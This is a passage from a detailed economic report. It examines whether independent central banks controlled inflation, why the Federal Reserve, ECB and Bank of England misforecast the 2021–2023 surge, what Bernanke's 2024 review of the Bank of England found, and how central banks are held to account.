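During the 2022 surge, inflation did not rise less in countries with more independent central banks. *Navigating the 2022 Inflation Surge* (Imam and Poghosyan, 2025) compared each country's inflation with its own average from 2019 to 2024. By the last quarter of 2022, inflation had risen by 2.2 percentage points more in countries with above-average legal independence than in the rest. The gap closed by late 2023. The rise was also somewhat larger in countries whose governors had not left irregularly in the previous five years, though the evidence for this was weaker.

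Inflation targets did not help either. Imam and Poghosyan compared 33 countries that had them with 37 that did not. The targeting countries raised interest rates more, yet their inflation rose about as much as in the others and then fell more slowly in 2023. The study left out Turkey and four other targeting countries because their inflation had exceeded 10% before the shock, which cast doubt on whether they were pursuing their targets. But leaving out Turkey also removed the clearest case of political control.

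Imam and Poghosyan suggest that independent central banks may have waited too long because they trusted the public to expect low inflation. Alternatively, these banks may have been in countries more exposed to the loss of Russian gas. The two economists reply that their method accounts for geography because it compares each country with its own average. That removes differences that are constant over time, such as persistently higher inflation, but not a difference that appeared only in 2022, when the war in Ukraine raised energy costs far more in Germany than in Chile.

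Stracca's results support the gas explanation. Reliance on imports from Russia, especially combined with strong growth after the pandemic, was the main predictor of how much inflation rose in advanced economies in 2022. The extra 2.2 points are therefore weak evidence that independence did harm. A large benefit from independence should still have been visible, and nobody has found one, although in the theory even the best central banker lets inflation rise for a while after such a shock.

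### How much credit independence deserves

Inflation in rich countries averaged roughly 9% a year in the decade after the 1973 oil shock and about 2% from the late 1990s to 2020. The 3.7-point estimate from Athanasopoulos and colleagues would account for about half of that fall in a country that moved from the bottom quarter of the index to the top, but many countries moved much less. American inflation fell from more than 13% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983 with no comparable change in the law. The fall came after Paul Volcker, the new Federal Reserve chairman, raised interest rates sharply and two presidents tolerated the recession that followed.

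Half is therefore close to the maximum for the rich countries as a group, and the true share due to changes in the law is probably well below it. Stracca's finding of no effect is too low a minimum. Almost every advanced economy in recent decades has let its central bank choose interest rates, so comparing them cannot show what would happen if politicians took that power back. The evidence on that question, from Nixon, Turkey and the political appointments, consistently points to higher inflation.

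Independence probably did more to keep inflation low after 1990 than to bring it down. Governments that had already decided to end high inflation gave their central banks more protection, and evidence from the British bond market suggests that this made the decision more believable. The gain seems to have come from keeping politicians from controlling interest rates. None of these studies tests whether the officials who set rates instead were especially wise.

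## What central banks got wrong in 2021–2023 and why

In 2021 and 2022, inflation in many countries rose to its highest level in more than thirty years. Independent central banks did not forecast the rise, and most were slow to react once it began. They have since argued that nobody could have foreseen a pandemic followed by a war, and that raising rates earlier would have done little good. The evidence supports this defence for most of the 2022 peak, but the defence is weaker on how slowly forecasts changed in 2021 and how long inflation lasted afterwards.

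### What the three largest banks expected and when they acted

In March 2021, days after Congress approved $1.9 trillion of extra spending, none of the Federal Reserve's 18 policymakers expected that year's inflation to exceed 2.5%. It was heading for 4.5% on a measure that excludes food and energy, according to Financial Advisor's *Why did almost nobody see inflation coming*. From April the committee attributed the rise largely to "transitory" factors, and its chairman, Jerome Powell, didn't drop the word until the end of November.

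The Bank of England also expected high inflation to be brief. Its August 2021 forecast had inflation peaking at 4.0% at the end of that year and returning gradually towards 2% by the end of 2023. Instead, inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022.

ECB officials at first considered the surge transitory because its causes lay outside the euro area, according to KBC's *Euro area inflation transitory after all*. Even in early 2022, ECB projections showed inflation falling below target in the medium term.

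| | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | December 2021 | December 2021 | August 2021 |
| Forecast for the end of 2022 (%) | 2.6 | about 2 | 2.6 |
| Outcome (%) | nearly 6 | 10 | 10.8 |
| First rate rise | March 2022 | July 2022, announced in June | December 2021 |

The outcomes are averages for the last quarter of 2022, so the British figure is below the monthly peak. Once the banks started raising interest rates, they raised them quickly. In August 2021 financial markets expected Bank Rate to rise by 0.45 percentage points in total, but by September 2023 the Bank of England had raised it by 5.15 points.

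### Whether any forecaster did clearly better

Håkanson and Laséen (2024), two economists at Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, compared its forecasting record with those of nine other central banks in *Cruising to victory or a dead heat*. They calculated the root mean square error (RMSE) of the forecasts each bank published between 2020 and 2022 for average inflation in 2021 and in 2022. They then divided each error by the difference between the country's highest and lowest inflation from 2013 to 2022, because they considered volatile inflation harder to forecast. The table gives the results for eight of the ten banks.

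| Central bank | RMSE for 2021 (points) | RMSE for 2022 (points) | Range of inflation (points) | 2022 RMSE divided by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| United States | 1.7 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| New Zealand | 2.3 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Sweden | 0.9 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0.9 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| Euro area | 1.2 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| Poland | 2.3 | 9.2 | 18.7 | 0.5 |
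| Czech Republic | 1.4 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 0.6 |

Norway's central bank won on the raw errors, but its lead disappeared after the adjustment, and Håkanson and Laséen called the contest a draw.

The adjustment is likely to give similar scores to banks that all missed the surge. Suppose two banks always forecast 2%, and inflation ranges from 0% to 6% in one country and from 0% to 12% in the other. Their worst misses are 4 and 10 points, but dividing by the ranges gives 0.67 and 0.83, which removes most of the difference. The adjustment also improves the score of a bank whose own slowness let inflation climb, as Håkanson and Laséen acknowledge. Still, a bank that had foreseen the surge would have had a ratio close to zero, and none of the ten did.

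Outside forecasters did no better. In May 2021, the median forecast among 36 private American forecasters was 2.3% inflation for that year, and as a group they put the chance of inflation above 4% at 0.5%. *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022) found that private forecasters and international institutions made errors about as large as the ECB's for the euro area. It noted that the Bank of Japan, an exception to the general pattern of underestimation, seems to have overestimated inflation in the year to March 2022, when cuts in mobile phone charges lowered it by about 1.1 percentage points.

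The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts inflation for most of the world. *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (Koch and Noureldin, 2023) found that its January forecasts were too high by an average of 0.1 percentage points in the 2010s, but too low by 1.7 points in 2021 and about 3.2 points in 2022. The 2022 figure is based on the IMF's own October estimates because final data were not yet available.

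### Splitting an error into causes

Everyone missed the surge, but that does not show whether events or faulty economics were to blame. The best-known attempt to separate the causes is a model by Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF.

Their model has four linked equations. In the first, wages grow faster when there are more vacancies for each unemployed person, when workers expect higher inflation, and when they are making up for past price rises. In the second, prices depend on wages, energy, food and shortages of goods. The other two describe how actual inflation affects the inflation the public expects over the next year and over the long run. Economists start the model at the end of 2019, feed in what happened to one driver, such as energy prices, and see how much inflation the model generates.

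The share of inflation that the model attributes to energy includes some of the reaction of workers and firms, which a central bank is supposed to limit. Suppose a jump in energy prices adds 3 points to inflation this year and nothing next year. Next year workers win back a third of what they lost, and firms pass the cost on, which adds 1 point. The model counts that point as an effect of energy, even though energy prices have stopped rising.

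Bernanke and Blanchard found that energy prices, food prices and shortages caused most of the rise in US inflation that began in 2021. Tight labour markets mattered less at first, but their effects lasted longer. Alvarez, Boz and colleagues (2024), writing for the IMF, reached a similar result with a statistical method that measures associations but does not prove causes. They found that a tight labour market had been the main driver of US inflation since mid-2022 and was still adding 2.5 percentage points in early 2024. It mattered much less in other advanced economies, where the spread of higher energy costs into other prices added more than 2.5 points at its peak.

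Most studies also attribute the largest share of euro area inflation to supply shocks, though demand may have become more important later, according to SUERF's *The fiscal sources of euro area inflation*. The split depends partly on the model. Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, observed in a speech that models with few variables tend to give demand a bigger role (Lane (2024), in *The 2021-2022 inflation surges and the monetary policy response*). He thinks those models leave out too much to describe such an unusual period. He was also defending decisions he had helped make, which would look worse if demand had played a larger role.

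### The British miss, point by point

The Bank of England's 2026 evaluation gives the most detailed account of a single error. The Bank's August 2021 forecast for inflation at the end of 2022 was 8.2 points too low. Energy prices explain about 4 points of the miss. The prices that Britain's trading partners charged for their exports also rose more than expected, which by the Bank's usual assumptions added almost 1 point. Bank staff estimate that these export prices added a further 2 points because British firms passed on the costs faster and more fully than in the past.

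The last 2 points are a different kind of error from the first 4. The Bank could not have known what gas would cost, but its economists do study how firms respond to higher costs. They estimated the 2 points after the event, by examining which prices had risen. They think firms had unusual freedom to raise prices because almost all of them faced the same shock at once while customers were keen to spend. That is plausible, and would have been hard to know in advance, but it means that roughly a quarter of the peak miss came from misunderstanding how the economy worked.

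The war in Ukraine does not account for all of the energy error either. Wholesale gas prices had already risen by more than 600% in the year to January 2022, before Russia invaded in late February. Russia's preparations may have contributed, since Lane notes that the build-up affected energy prices in 2021. Like other central banks, the Bank of England based its near-term energy assumptions on futures prices, which traders agree on in advance for later delivery. The gas price it assumed in August 2021 for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% below the actual one. Chahad and colleagues calculated that assuming unchanged oil prices instead would have reduced the ECB's errors only slightly.

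The breakdown of the ECB's error looks similar to the British one. The bank's December 2021 projection for inflation at the end of 2022 was almost 8 percentage points too low. *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model* (Angelini, Darracq Pariès and Zimic, 2025) attributes about 70% of the error in the ECB's main model for that quarter to energy and food. The figure comes from rerunning the model with the food and energy prices that consumers actually paid. Those prices are part of the inflation index, so the rerun gave the model part of what it was supposed to predict. The 70% shows that much of the inflation was in food and energy, but it overstates how much of the inflation the model could explain.

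Energy prices also became a weaker excuse for the ECB's inflation forecast errors over time. Wrong assumptions about external conditions, mainly energy prices, explained about three-quarters of those errors up to early 2022. *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2023) found that energy's share declined during 2022.

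### Why inflation stayed high after energy prices fell

In Britain, energy prices don't excuse the forecast errors for the period after the peak. The Bank of England's two-year-ahead forecasts from August 2021 onwards were too low by an average of nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. (The 3.9-point bias given earlier for 2022–25 is larger because it also covers forecasts from before August 2021.) Wholesale energy prices fell further than the Bank assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, which alone should have made inflation two years later lower than forecast.

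The Bank's main explanation is that higher inflation raised people's expectations, which raised wages and then prices again. Using its British version of the Bernanke–Blanchard model, the Bank estimates that these second-round effects added almost 1 point to inflation in late 2023. Its committee added its own allowance for such effects to the forecasts, which made the errors smaller on average, but not by enough. The Bank also forecast a long fall in global export prices, but the fall was short and mild, and this explains another half point of the average two-year-ahead error.

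Part of the gap remains unexplained. The Bank suggests that workers may have become less willing to accept cuts in real pay, or that firms may now raise prices more for a given rise in wages, but it has not shown that either happened. The euro area had a milder version of the same problem. Angelini and colleagues removed about 60% of the average error in forecasts of inflation excluding food and energy by assuming that energy costs feed more strongly into other prices. They chose that assumption after seeing the outcome, so it helps describe the error but does less to excuse the forecasters.

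The critics have a strong case here. Willem Buiter and Ebrahim Rahbari argue in Project Syndicate's *Why Have Inflation Forecasts Been So Wrong* that models are of little use if they work only in stable conditions. By 2023 the Bank of England already knew about the war and the gas shock, and it had to judge how British workers and firms would respond. That judgment is close to the core of a central bank's expertise, because its job is to control inflation.

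### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Some economists did warn of high inflation. In February 2021 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, argued that President Biden's $1.9 trillion spending plan was far larger than the shortfall in demand it was meant to fill and could set off inflation of a kind not seen in a generation. Blanchard gave a similar warning that month.

They were right that American inflation would rise sharply, as it did in 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine. They were less right about the reason. They feared an overheated economy with too few workers, but in the model that Blanchard later built with Bernanke, most of the initial rise came from energy, food and shortages. Strong demand was one cause of the shortages, however, so the two explanations overlap. One successful warning is also weak evidence of forecasting skill. In 2010 a group of prominent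 economists warned that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases risked high inflation, but inflation stayed low for a decade.

Koch and Noureldin tested whether forecasters ignored information they already had. They compared the size of the support packages governments had announced by the end of 2020 with the errors in the IMF's January 2021 forecasts of inflation excluding food and energy. Among advanced economies, an extra 10% of GDP in support was associated with an error about 0.7 percentage points larger. If the forecasts had made full use of the information available, their errors would not have been related to the size of the packages.

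The result disappears without Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, as Koch and Noureldin stress. Another reason for caution is that their measure stops at the end of 2020, so it leaves out the plan that Summers attacked. Some of the American error must reflect that plan, which Congress had not yet passed. They also found that bigger packages did not lead forecasters to underestimate growth. Forecasters seem to have judged the boost to spending about right but overestimated how much more the economy could produce.

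The Federal Reserve's officials had less excuse than the IMF, because they knew about the plan when they made their projections in March 2021. Their error was as much overconfidence as poor judgement. That spring, an official could reasonably have expected 2.3% inflation while still seeing a serious risk of 4%. Few people saw that risk, as the private forecasters' 0.5% probability shows.

The case against forecasters gets stronger as 2021 goes on. If a forecaster responds fully to news, the size of a revision should not help to predict the error that remains. Koch and Noureldin estimated this equation for 54 economies from 2011 to 2022:

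forecast error = α + β × latest revision to the forecast

Suppose β is 0.5 and the IMF raises its forecast from 3% to 4%. Leaving α aside, inflation will then average 4.5%, so the IMF should have raised its forecast by another half point. β was positive and statistically significant in 21 of the 54 economies. From early 2021 to the autumn of 2022, the IMF's forecasts for just one quarter ahead were too low by about 1.8 points on average, and the gap widened until early 2022 even though the IMF kept raising its forecasts. The ECB's one-quarter-ahead forecasts also missed in the same direction for several quarters in a row.

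Two central banks illustrate how attention to inflation could affect forecasts. In November 2021 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand raised its forecast for 2022 inflation by almost 2 percentage points, after domestic inflation had jumped by 1.5 points in a single quarter. Swedish inflation had risen by only a quarter of a point over the same period, and the Riksbank kept its forecast low. The Riksbank's forecasts of November 2021 and February 2022 were among the worst from the ten banks. Håkanson and Laséen accept that it would probably have done better if it had paid more attention to what was happening abroad.

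Revising forecasts faster also carries a risk. After forecasters had learned to expect more inflation, they overestimated it as it fell. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve's median projection for end-of-year inflation excluding food and energy was 3.9%. Addis Fortune reports an outcome of 3.2%, below even the lowest projection from any official, 3.6%. The banks' defence mostly holds for the start of the surge, but by the end of 2021 forecasters had enough evidence to revise faster than they did.

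### What earlier rate rises would have achieved

It seems that better forecasts would have led central banks to make different decisions. Critics blame the Federal Reserve's delay partly on the strategy it adopted in 2020, which put more emphasis on full employment. Employ America, an advocacy group, replies in *In defense of the 2020 Fed framework's emphasis on full employment* that officials had said they would raise rates early if the inflation outlook worsened, and that they waited because their forecasts remained benign for much of 2021. Lane makes a similar case for the ECB. When its staff fed the forecasts of the time into two policy models, the recommended interest rates were close to those the ECB set, except that one model would have started a quarter earlier.

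This defence shifts only some of the blame from the decisions to the forecasts. The same officials had seen their forecasts prove too low quarter after quarter, and deciding how far to trust them was part of their job.

Several economists have estimated what an earlier start would have achieved.

| Estimate | Alternative policy | Effect on inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox, United States | Start in spring 2021, nine months or so earlier | 5.9% in early 2023, against an actual 5.8% | Preventing the surge would have taken a very sharp recession |
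| Barnichon, United States | Moderate rises from March 2021, with perfect foresight | About 1 point lower in June 2022 | Unemployment about 2 points higher |
| Lane, euro area | Best policy from late 2021, with perfect foresight | Peak of about 8% instead of 10% | Quarterly growth 1 to 2 points lower |

The first estimate is by David Wilcox of Bloomberg Economics, a former head of the Federal Reserve's research division (Fortune, 2023). The second is by Regis Barnichon of the San Francisco Fed (2022). Unemployment would have been near 6% (BNN Bloomberg, 2022), which means more than 3 million extra Americans out of work. Lane also found that the ECB's one-quarter delay in 2022 changed inflation by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

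All three estimates imply that most of the surge would have happened anyway. Even a euro area central bank that knew the future would have let inflation reach four times its target. Two of the three come from people assessing their own institutions, but the larger problem is that the estimates rely on models built on pre-pandemic experience, when inflation responded weakly to the strength of the economy. Such models imply that lowering inflation is slow and does a lot of economic damage. Alvarez and colleagues found that the response became much stronger during the surge, because firms in many industries had reached the limit of what they could produce. When that happens, a small cut in demand lowers prices a lot.

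In Koch and Noureldin's figures, an extra point of output went with about 0.15 points more inflation before the pandemic. In 2021, each point by which growth exceeded forecasts went with about 0.4 points of unexpected inflation. At the 2021 ratio, lowering output by 2 points would reduce inflation by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 at the earlier one. These figures compare countries, so they are only a rough guide to what policy could do in one of them, but they suggest that earlier interest rate rises might have reduced inflation more, and with less lost output, than the standard models imply. The effect would still have been too small to bring a 10% peak down to 3%.

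The countries that raised rates early do little to settle this. Brazil started in the first quarter of 2021, Hungary in the second, and Chile, Mexico and South Korea in the third. Some of these countries had less room to wait because their wages or prices rose automatically with past inflation. Håkanson and Laséen note that inflation rose more in countries that raised rates later, but only when they exclude Poland and the Czech Republic. Poland raised rates early and had the widest swing in inflation of the ten countries compared. Among the remaining eight, those that raised rates late included Sweden and the euro area, which were also closer to the energy shock. Central banks also did not need better forecasts to act early, since New Zealand and Poland both did so and had the largest forecast errors for 2021.

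### How inflation came down

The central banks' best defence against their critics is how well economies did afterwards. Inflation fell in many advanced economies with relatively little loss of employment, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2024). The feared spiral, in which wages and prices push each other up, did not develop, and people's long-term expectations of inflation stayed roughly stable. British output held up much better than the Bank of England had forecast in late 2022, when it expected a prolonged contraction.

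British inflation returned close to the path that the Bank of England had forecast in August 2021, but only in mid-2024, after prices had risen far more than the Bank had expected. Those prices did not come back down. Some people take the return of lower inflation as proof that the surge was temporary after all, but officials who called it "transitory" in 2021 meant that it would last months, and in that sense they were wrong.

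How much credit the rate rises deserve is less clear. The IMF attributes some of the fall in inflation to luck, because energy prices fell faster than expected and immigration helped to fill vacancies. The strong link between demand and inflation also meant that the rate rises did less economic damage than usual. Lane reports that without the rate rises, euro area inflation would have been about 2 points higher on average in each year from 2023 to 2026. Angelini and colleagues, using only one of the ECB's models, put the difference at 0.7 points at the end of 2024. They get 2 points for that year by assuming that the public would have stopped believing in the target, as Americans did in the 1970s. The ECB's credit therefore depends largely on whether Europeans would have lost that belief if it had done nothing, which cannot be observed.

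## What the official reviews found and changed

The inflation surge led to official reviews of central banks. Official reviewers can see things that outside economists cannot. When the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting, he and his team held about 60 interviews, and he sat in on the meetings where the committee settled an interest rate decision. But reviewers mostly answer the questions they are given, and the institution under review often chooses those questions.

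### Who ordered each review

| Central bank | Who ordered the review | Who carried it out | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (2022) | The bank, under a legal duty | The bank | Its own policy over the previous five years |
| Australia (2023) | The government | A panel of three outsiders | Objectives, decisions, governance and culture |
| Sweden | Parliament | Three academic economists | The conduct of monetary policy |
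| England (2024) | The bank's board of directors | Bernanke | Forecasting, but not past decisions |
| United States (2025) | The Federal Reserve | Its officials and staff | Strategy and communication, but not the 2% target |
| Euro area (2025) | The ECB | Its officials and staff | Strategy, but not the 2% target |

New Zealand's central bank accepted that, with hindsight, it could have raised rates earlier in 2021, but concluded that doing so would not have prevented high inflation. The bank had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but other economists' estimates for the United States and the euro area also suggest that earlier rate rises would not have prevented high inflation there.

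During the pandemic, the Reserve Bank of Australia said it did not expect to raise its interest rate until 2024 at the earliest. It raised the rate in May 2022, after many households had borrowed relying on that guidance. The panel that reviewed the bank made 51 recommendations, and the government moved interest rate decisions to a new specialist board, which began work in March 2025.

The Federal Reserve and the ECB used their reviews mainly to decide how to act in future, and neither review was an independent inquiry into the decisions of 2021. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve abandoned its 2020 plan to let inflation run moderately above 2% after a period below it. It also removed wording that had focused its employment goal only on shortfalls. The ECB kept its strategy largely intact and promised a forceful or persistent response to large, lasting departures from its target in either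 direction.

### What Bernanke found at the Bank of England

In his review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) compared the Bank's forecasts with those of other central banks and saw little reason to single out the Bank for criticism. From spring 2021 to autumn 2023, the root mean square error of year-ahead inflation forecasts was 4.6 percentage points for the Bank, 3.1 for the Bank of Canada, 5.0 for the Riksbank, and 4.7 for the average forecast of outside economists.

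His most serious criticism was of the tools. The data software was so out of date that finding a data series or drawing a chart could require extra programs. Staff often had to move results from one model to another by hand. These problems slowed each quarterly forecast, and producing the forecasts left staff little time to repair the system.

Staff no longer used COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, to estimate how interest rates affect the economy, which is the main thing a rate-setting committee needs to know. COMPASS did not model energy or finance in detail. It also assumed that people's long-run inflation expectations stay at 2%, which tends to bring inflation back to target in its simulations. Because of that assumption, it could not be used to detect whether the public was losing faith in the target.

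Bernanke also criticised what he called incrementalism. Staff started each forecast by making small changes to the previous one. The committee then added its own adjustments, which usually carried over to the next round. If a model understates how much wages rise after prices do, for example, the committee can add half a point to forecast wage growth one quarter and another half point the next. Each forecast then looks sensible, but nobody fixes the model. Something similar seems to have happened after 2021, when the committee repeatedly allowed for stronger wage effects than its models implied and still allowed too little.

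Staffing made this harder to correct. In a survey of 120 people in the teams that feed into the forecast, only 45% of those with doctorates said they spent substantial or moderate time on it, compared with 73% of the rest. Staff averaged about three years' experience in a role, because many thought changing jobs was the best route to promotion.

### Too much weight on one forecast

The Bank relied on a single central forecast to guide and explain its decisions. Its policy summaries averaged 920 words, about twice the length of other central banks' statements, and much of the extra length was detail about the economy and the forecast.

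A committee cannot determine which interest rate to choose from a single forecast. If inflation is forecast to be 3% at the rates markets expect, those rates are probably too low, but the committee still doesn't know whether to add half a point or two points. It needs forecasts at several rates to decide. Bernanke took this argument from the economist Lars Svensson.

The central forecast could also describe a future that the committee did not expect. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would do nothing more about household energy bills, although most people expected the government to act. In November 2022 the Bank again forecast a long recession, largely because it assumed that interest rates would follow market expectations, which were probably higher than the committee's own. The Bank stated these assumptions, but newspaper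 readers could easily miss them.

Bernanke noted in a footnote that several people had told him they wondered whether the forecast informed the interest rate decision or was produced alongside it as a justification. If officials shape a forecast partly to support a decision they already favour, anyone judging the Bank by the forecast's errors learns less about what officials really expected.

Bernanke made twelve recommendations. Four concerned data and models, including replacing or completely overhauling COMPASS. He wanted staff to trace the causes of large errors and meet the committee regularly to consider changing the models themselves. He also wanted the Bank to reward expertise and to prepare and publish alternative scenarios, forecasts based on different assumptions about, for example, energy prices or interest rates. He advised the Bank to put less emphasis on the central forecast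 in its public statements and to drop its fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as shaded bands. His last recommendation was that the Bank repair its forecasting tools before making the other changes.

He did not recommend that the committee publish its own forecast of interest rates, as the central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand do. He described the advantages at some length but left the question for later discussion because he considered the change so consequential.

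### What the critics wanted him to ask

The terms of reference specified a forward-looking review "rather than an ex-post review of policy decisions". Many responses in Aikman and Barwell's collection *The Bernanke Review*, published by King's College London, call the review a missed opportunity.

The editors quote an unnamed economist who argued that the Bank's mistakes came from its judgements about the economy and the effects of its bond purchases. Those judgements would have led to the same policy whether the Bank presented them in fan charts or scenarios. This is a good objection to the recommendations about communication, but a weaker one to the advice to investigate errors and rebuild the models, because following that advice could change the judgements.

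Sushil Wadhwani, a former member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, thought Bernanke had let the Bank "off lightly". Some economists, including former committee members, had warned of higher inflation as early as November 2020, when the Bank was still buying bonds to stimulate the economy. They based their warnings partly on fast growth in the money supply. Wadhwani doubted that Bernanke's reforms would have made the committee listen, because the new model would probably leave out the money supply too. He wanted a committee with more varied backgrounds. A few correct warnings do not prove that the Bank should have followed them, but a review of the Bank's decisions could have examined how the committee weighed them at the time.

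Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* compared Bernanke to a management consultant who recommends what the executives already want. The Bank had begun replacing its data software before Bernanke reported. Giles also asked how the Bank's governance had let its models get into such a state. That question was awkward for the Court, the Bank's board of directors, which had commissioned the review and was also responsible for overseeing the Bank. David Aikman, a former Bank economist, wrote in the same collection that Parliament questioned the Bank about its forecasts but hardly ever about how it produced them.

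Peter Westaway, who once reviewed the Bank's models, disagreed that the Bank had escaped blame it deserved. He pointed out that its forecasts were no worse than others' and that even perfect knowledge of the shocks would have left inflation well above target. He accepted that the Bank had neglected its software.

Some critics thought the review was too narrow even on forecasting. In the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, David Hendry and John Muellbauer argue that Bernanke overlooked a weakness of many standard models. Their forecasts return to the economy's old average, so they keep making the same error after a lasting change. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, overestimated productivity growth for about a decade in this way. Hendry and Muellbauer report that a version of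 the office's model designed to adapt after such a change would have cut the root mean squared error (RMSE) of its forecasts by 75% in the decade after 2010. The gain is large, but they chose a case where the old average was clearly the wrong guide.

### Advice that the Bank had heard before

David Stockton had given the Bank some of the same advice as Bernanke twelve years earlier. His 2012 review warned about incrementalism, suggested rewarding specialist expertise and recommended publishing alternative scenarios. The Bank published scenarios in February and May 2015 but did not do so regularly. It never adopted his proposal that the committee vote on the forecast. Shamik Dhar, who ran the forecast process in the 1990s, recalled in Aikman and Barwell's collection that poor forecasting tools and the limited role of staff with doctorates were already problems then.

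Hendry and Muellbauer accuse the Bank of having been "adept at ducking" advice it dislikes. They say it ignored the economist Adrian Pagan's earlier recommendation to develop a small model selected automatically from the data.

The Bank did follow much of the advice in a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, now the Federal Reserve's chairman. It cut its policy meetings from twelve a year to eight, began publishing minutes on the day of the decision and agreed to release transcripts after eight years. One likely reason for the difference is that anyone can see whether minutes appear on time. Maintaining models takes staff time every year, and outsiders cannot easily tell when the Bank stops doing it.

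### What changed after 2024

In its response, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. It agreed that putting less weight on the central forecast might work better when shocks are large. But it defended its practice of using one forecast both to make and to explain decisions, saying this had worked well when shocks were small.

One change was to describe the forecast as a "reasonable baseline" instead of the "best collective judgement". The old description was misleading because a forecast negotiated among nine people might match none of their views. The new wording is more accurate, but it also makes it easier for them to disown a bad forecast.

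The scenarios now in the Bank's reports have a similar drawback. Outsiders can score the ranges in fan charts against outcomes, but Aikman saw no clear way to score scenarios. Charles Goodhart, in the King's College London collection, added that choosing a few scenarios from a huge number is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. One answer is to give each scenario a probability. Dhar does this at the investment firm where he works, and combines the results into a fan chart.

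The Bank has improved most clearly in how it evaluates its forecast errors. Giles had complained that it would examine its mistakes in private. It has since published its January 2026 evaluation and the code for the tests, and the results were often unflattering, especially for unemployment. The Bank has therefore shown that it can report honestly on its forecasts, but not that it can do the same when judging its interest rate decisions.

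### The energy shock of 2026

Soon after the reforms, Britain faced a shock similar to the one that had prompted them. In early 2026 inflation was falling, and the Bank expected it to be close to 2% from April. Then conflict in the Gulf disrupted energy supplies. Taylor (2026), an external member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, says in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* that the Bank raised its inflation projection for the third quarter by 1.4 percentage points between February and April. The Monetary Policy Committee held Bank Rate at 3.75% from March to July. Inflation had reached 3.3% by the April meeting, but fell to 2.6% in June.

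Alan Taylor used the scenarios much as Bernanke had intended. In April he thought the most likely outcomes lay between a mild scenario and the path based on the Bank's standard treatment of energy prices. He voted to hold the rate as insurance against a scenario in which energy prices stayed high and pushed up wages. Readers can see what he expected and what risk he was guarding against, which they could not learn from his vote alone. But the Bank had also published scenarios about energy prices in 2021 and 2022, so publishing them in 2026 is weak evidence of reform.

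Taylor criticised the central forecast, which still relied on the interest rates that markets expected. He argued that these rates were too high, and that the Bank had to assume boosts to demand that never came in order to make the forecast work. Successive forecasts from February 2025 to early 2026 showed lower inflation and a weaker economy, even though they also assumed lower interest rates, which should have had the opposite effect. These repeated revisions in one direction fit Bernanke's warning about incrementalism. The Bank had been slow to recognise rising inflation after 2021, and Taylor argued that it was now slow to recognise that the pressure was easing.

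Taylor has a stake in this, because he had voted for lower rates before the shock and an inflation forecast that was too high would help to justify those votes. He also thinks that scenarios cannot replace the central forecast, because each one has to start from a baseline.

This was also an easier test than 2022, because demand was weaker, unemployment was higher, and most private employers had agreed their 2026 pay rises before energy prices jumped. The effect on wages may not be clear until employers negotiate pay for 2027. By the summer, inflation was lower than expected, but that might have happened without the reforms.

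### How far to trust a review that the bank commissions

Bernanke's harshest findings are probably reliable, because a central bank has little reason to invite criticism of its own software and staffing. His more favourable finding, that the Bank forecast about as well as others, is also believable because it rests on published figures. Two economists at the Riksbank separately reached a similar conclusion.

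The review's omissions are harder to trust. The Court's terms of reference excluded past decisions, so the review doesn't show whether those decisions would have survived scrutiny. Richard Barwell, the collection's other editor, presumed that opposition inside the Bank was why Bernanke made no formal recommendation on publishing interest rate forecasts, though Bernanke's own explanation may be complete. Pagan, in the same collection, gave an independent reason for caution: people in Australia had treated the central bank's suggested path for interest rates as what would happen.

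If the government commissions the review, ministers who dislike high interest rates could choose reviewers who agree with them. That does not seem to have happened in Australia, where the panel recommended abolishing the government's power to overrule the central bank. But a less scrupulous government could use the same procedure to put pressure on central bank officials.

Sweden's approach seems better than either. Its parliament has commissioned outside evaluations since the mid-2000s, in calm years as well as bad ones, so a review does not depend on the central bank agreeing to it or a minister being angry. Robert Wood, another former Bank economist, wants the British Parliament to order reviews every five years or so and give the reviewers the same access to staff that Bernanke had.

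Even so, Parliament would have to choose from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for central banks or might want to. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Anna Seim carried out the Swedish evaluation after the surge, and Seim joined the Riksbank's executive board in 2024. Parliament could reduce the risk by requiring reviewers to publish their evidence. Much of the evidence on the Bank of England's 2021 decisions is in meeting transcripts that the public will not see until 2030.

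## How central banks are held to account in practice

Outside reviews happen only every few years. In between, central banks answer for their results through routine procedures such as letters, hearings and published votes. Nearly all of these require officials to explain themselves, and very few carry a penalty.

### What happens when inflation misses the target

Britain has the most formal procedure. When inflation is more than 1 percentage point above or below the 2% target, the Bank of England's governor must write an open letter to the chancellor, the country's finance minister. The governor has to explain why inflation has moved, what the committee is doing about it, when it expects inflation to return to target, and how its approach fits the government's objectives. If inflation is still that far off three months later, the governor writes again.

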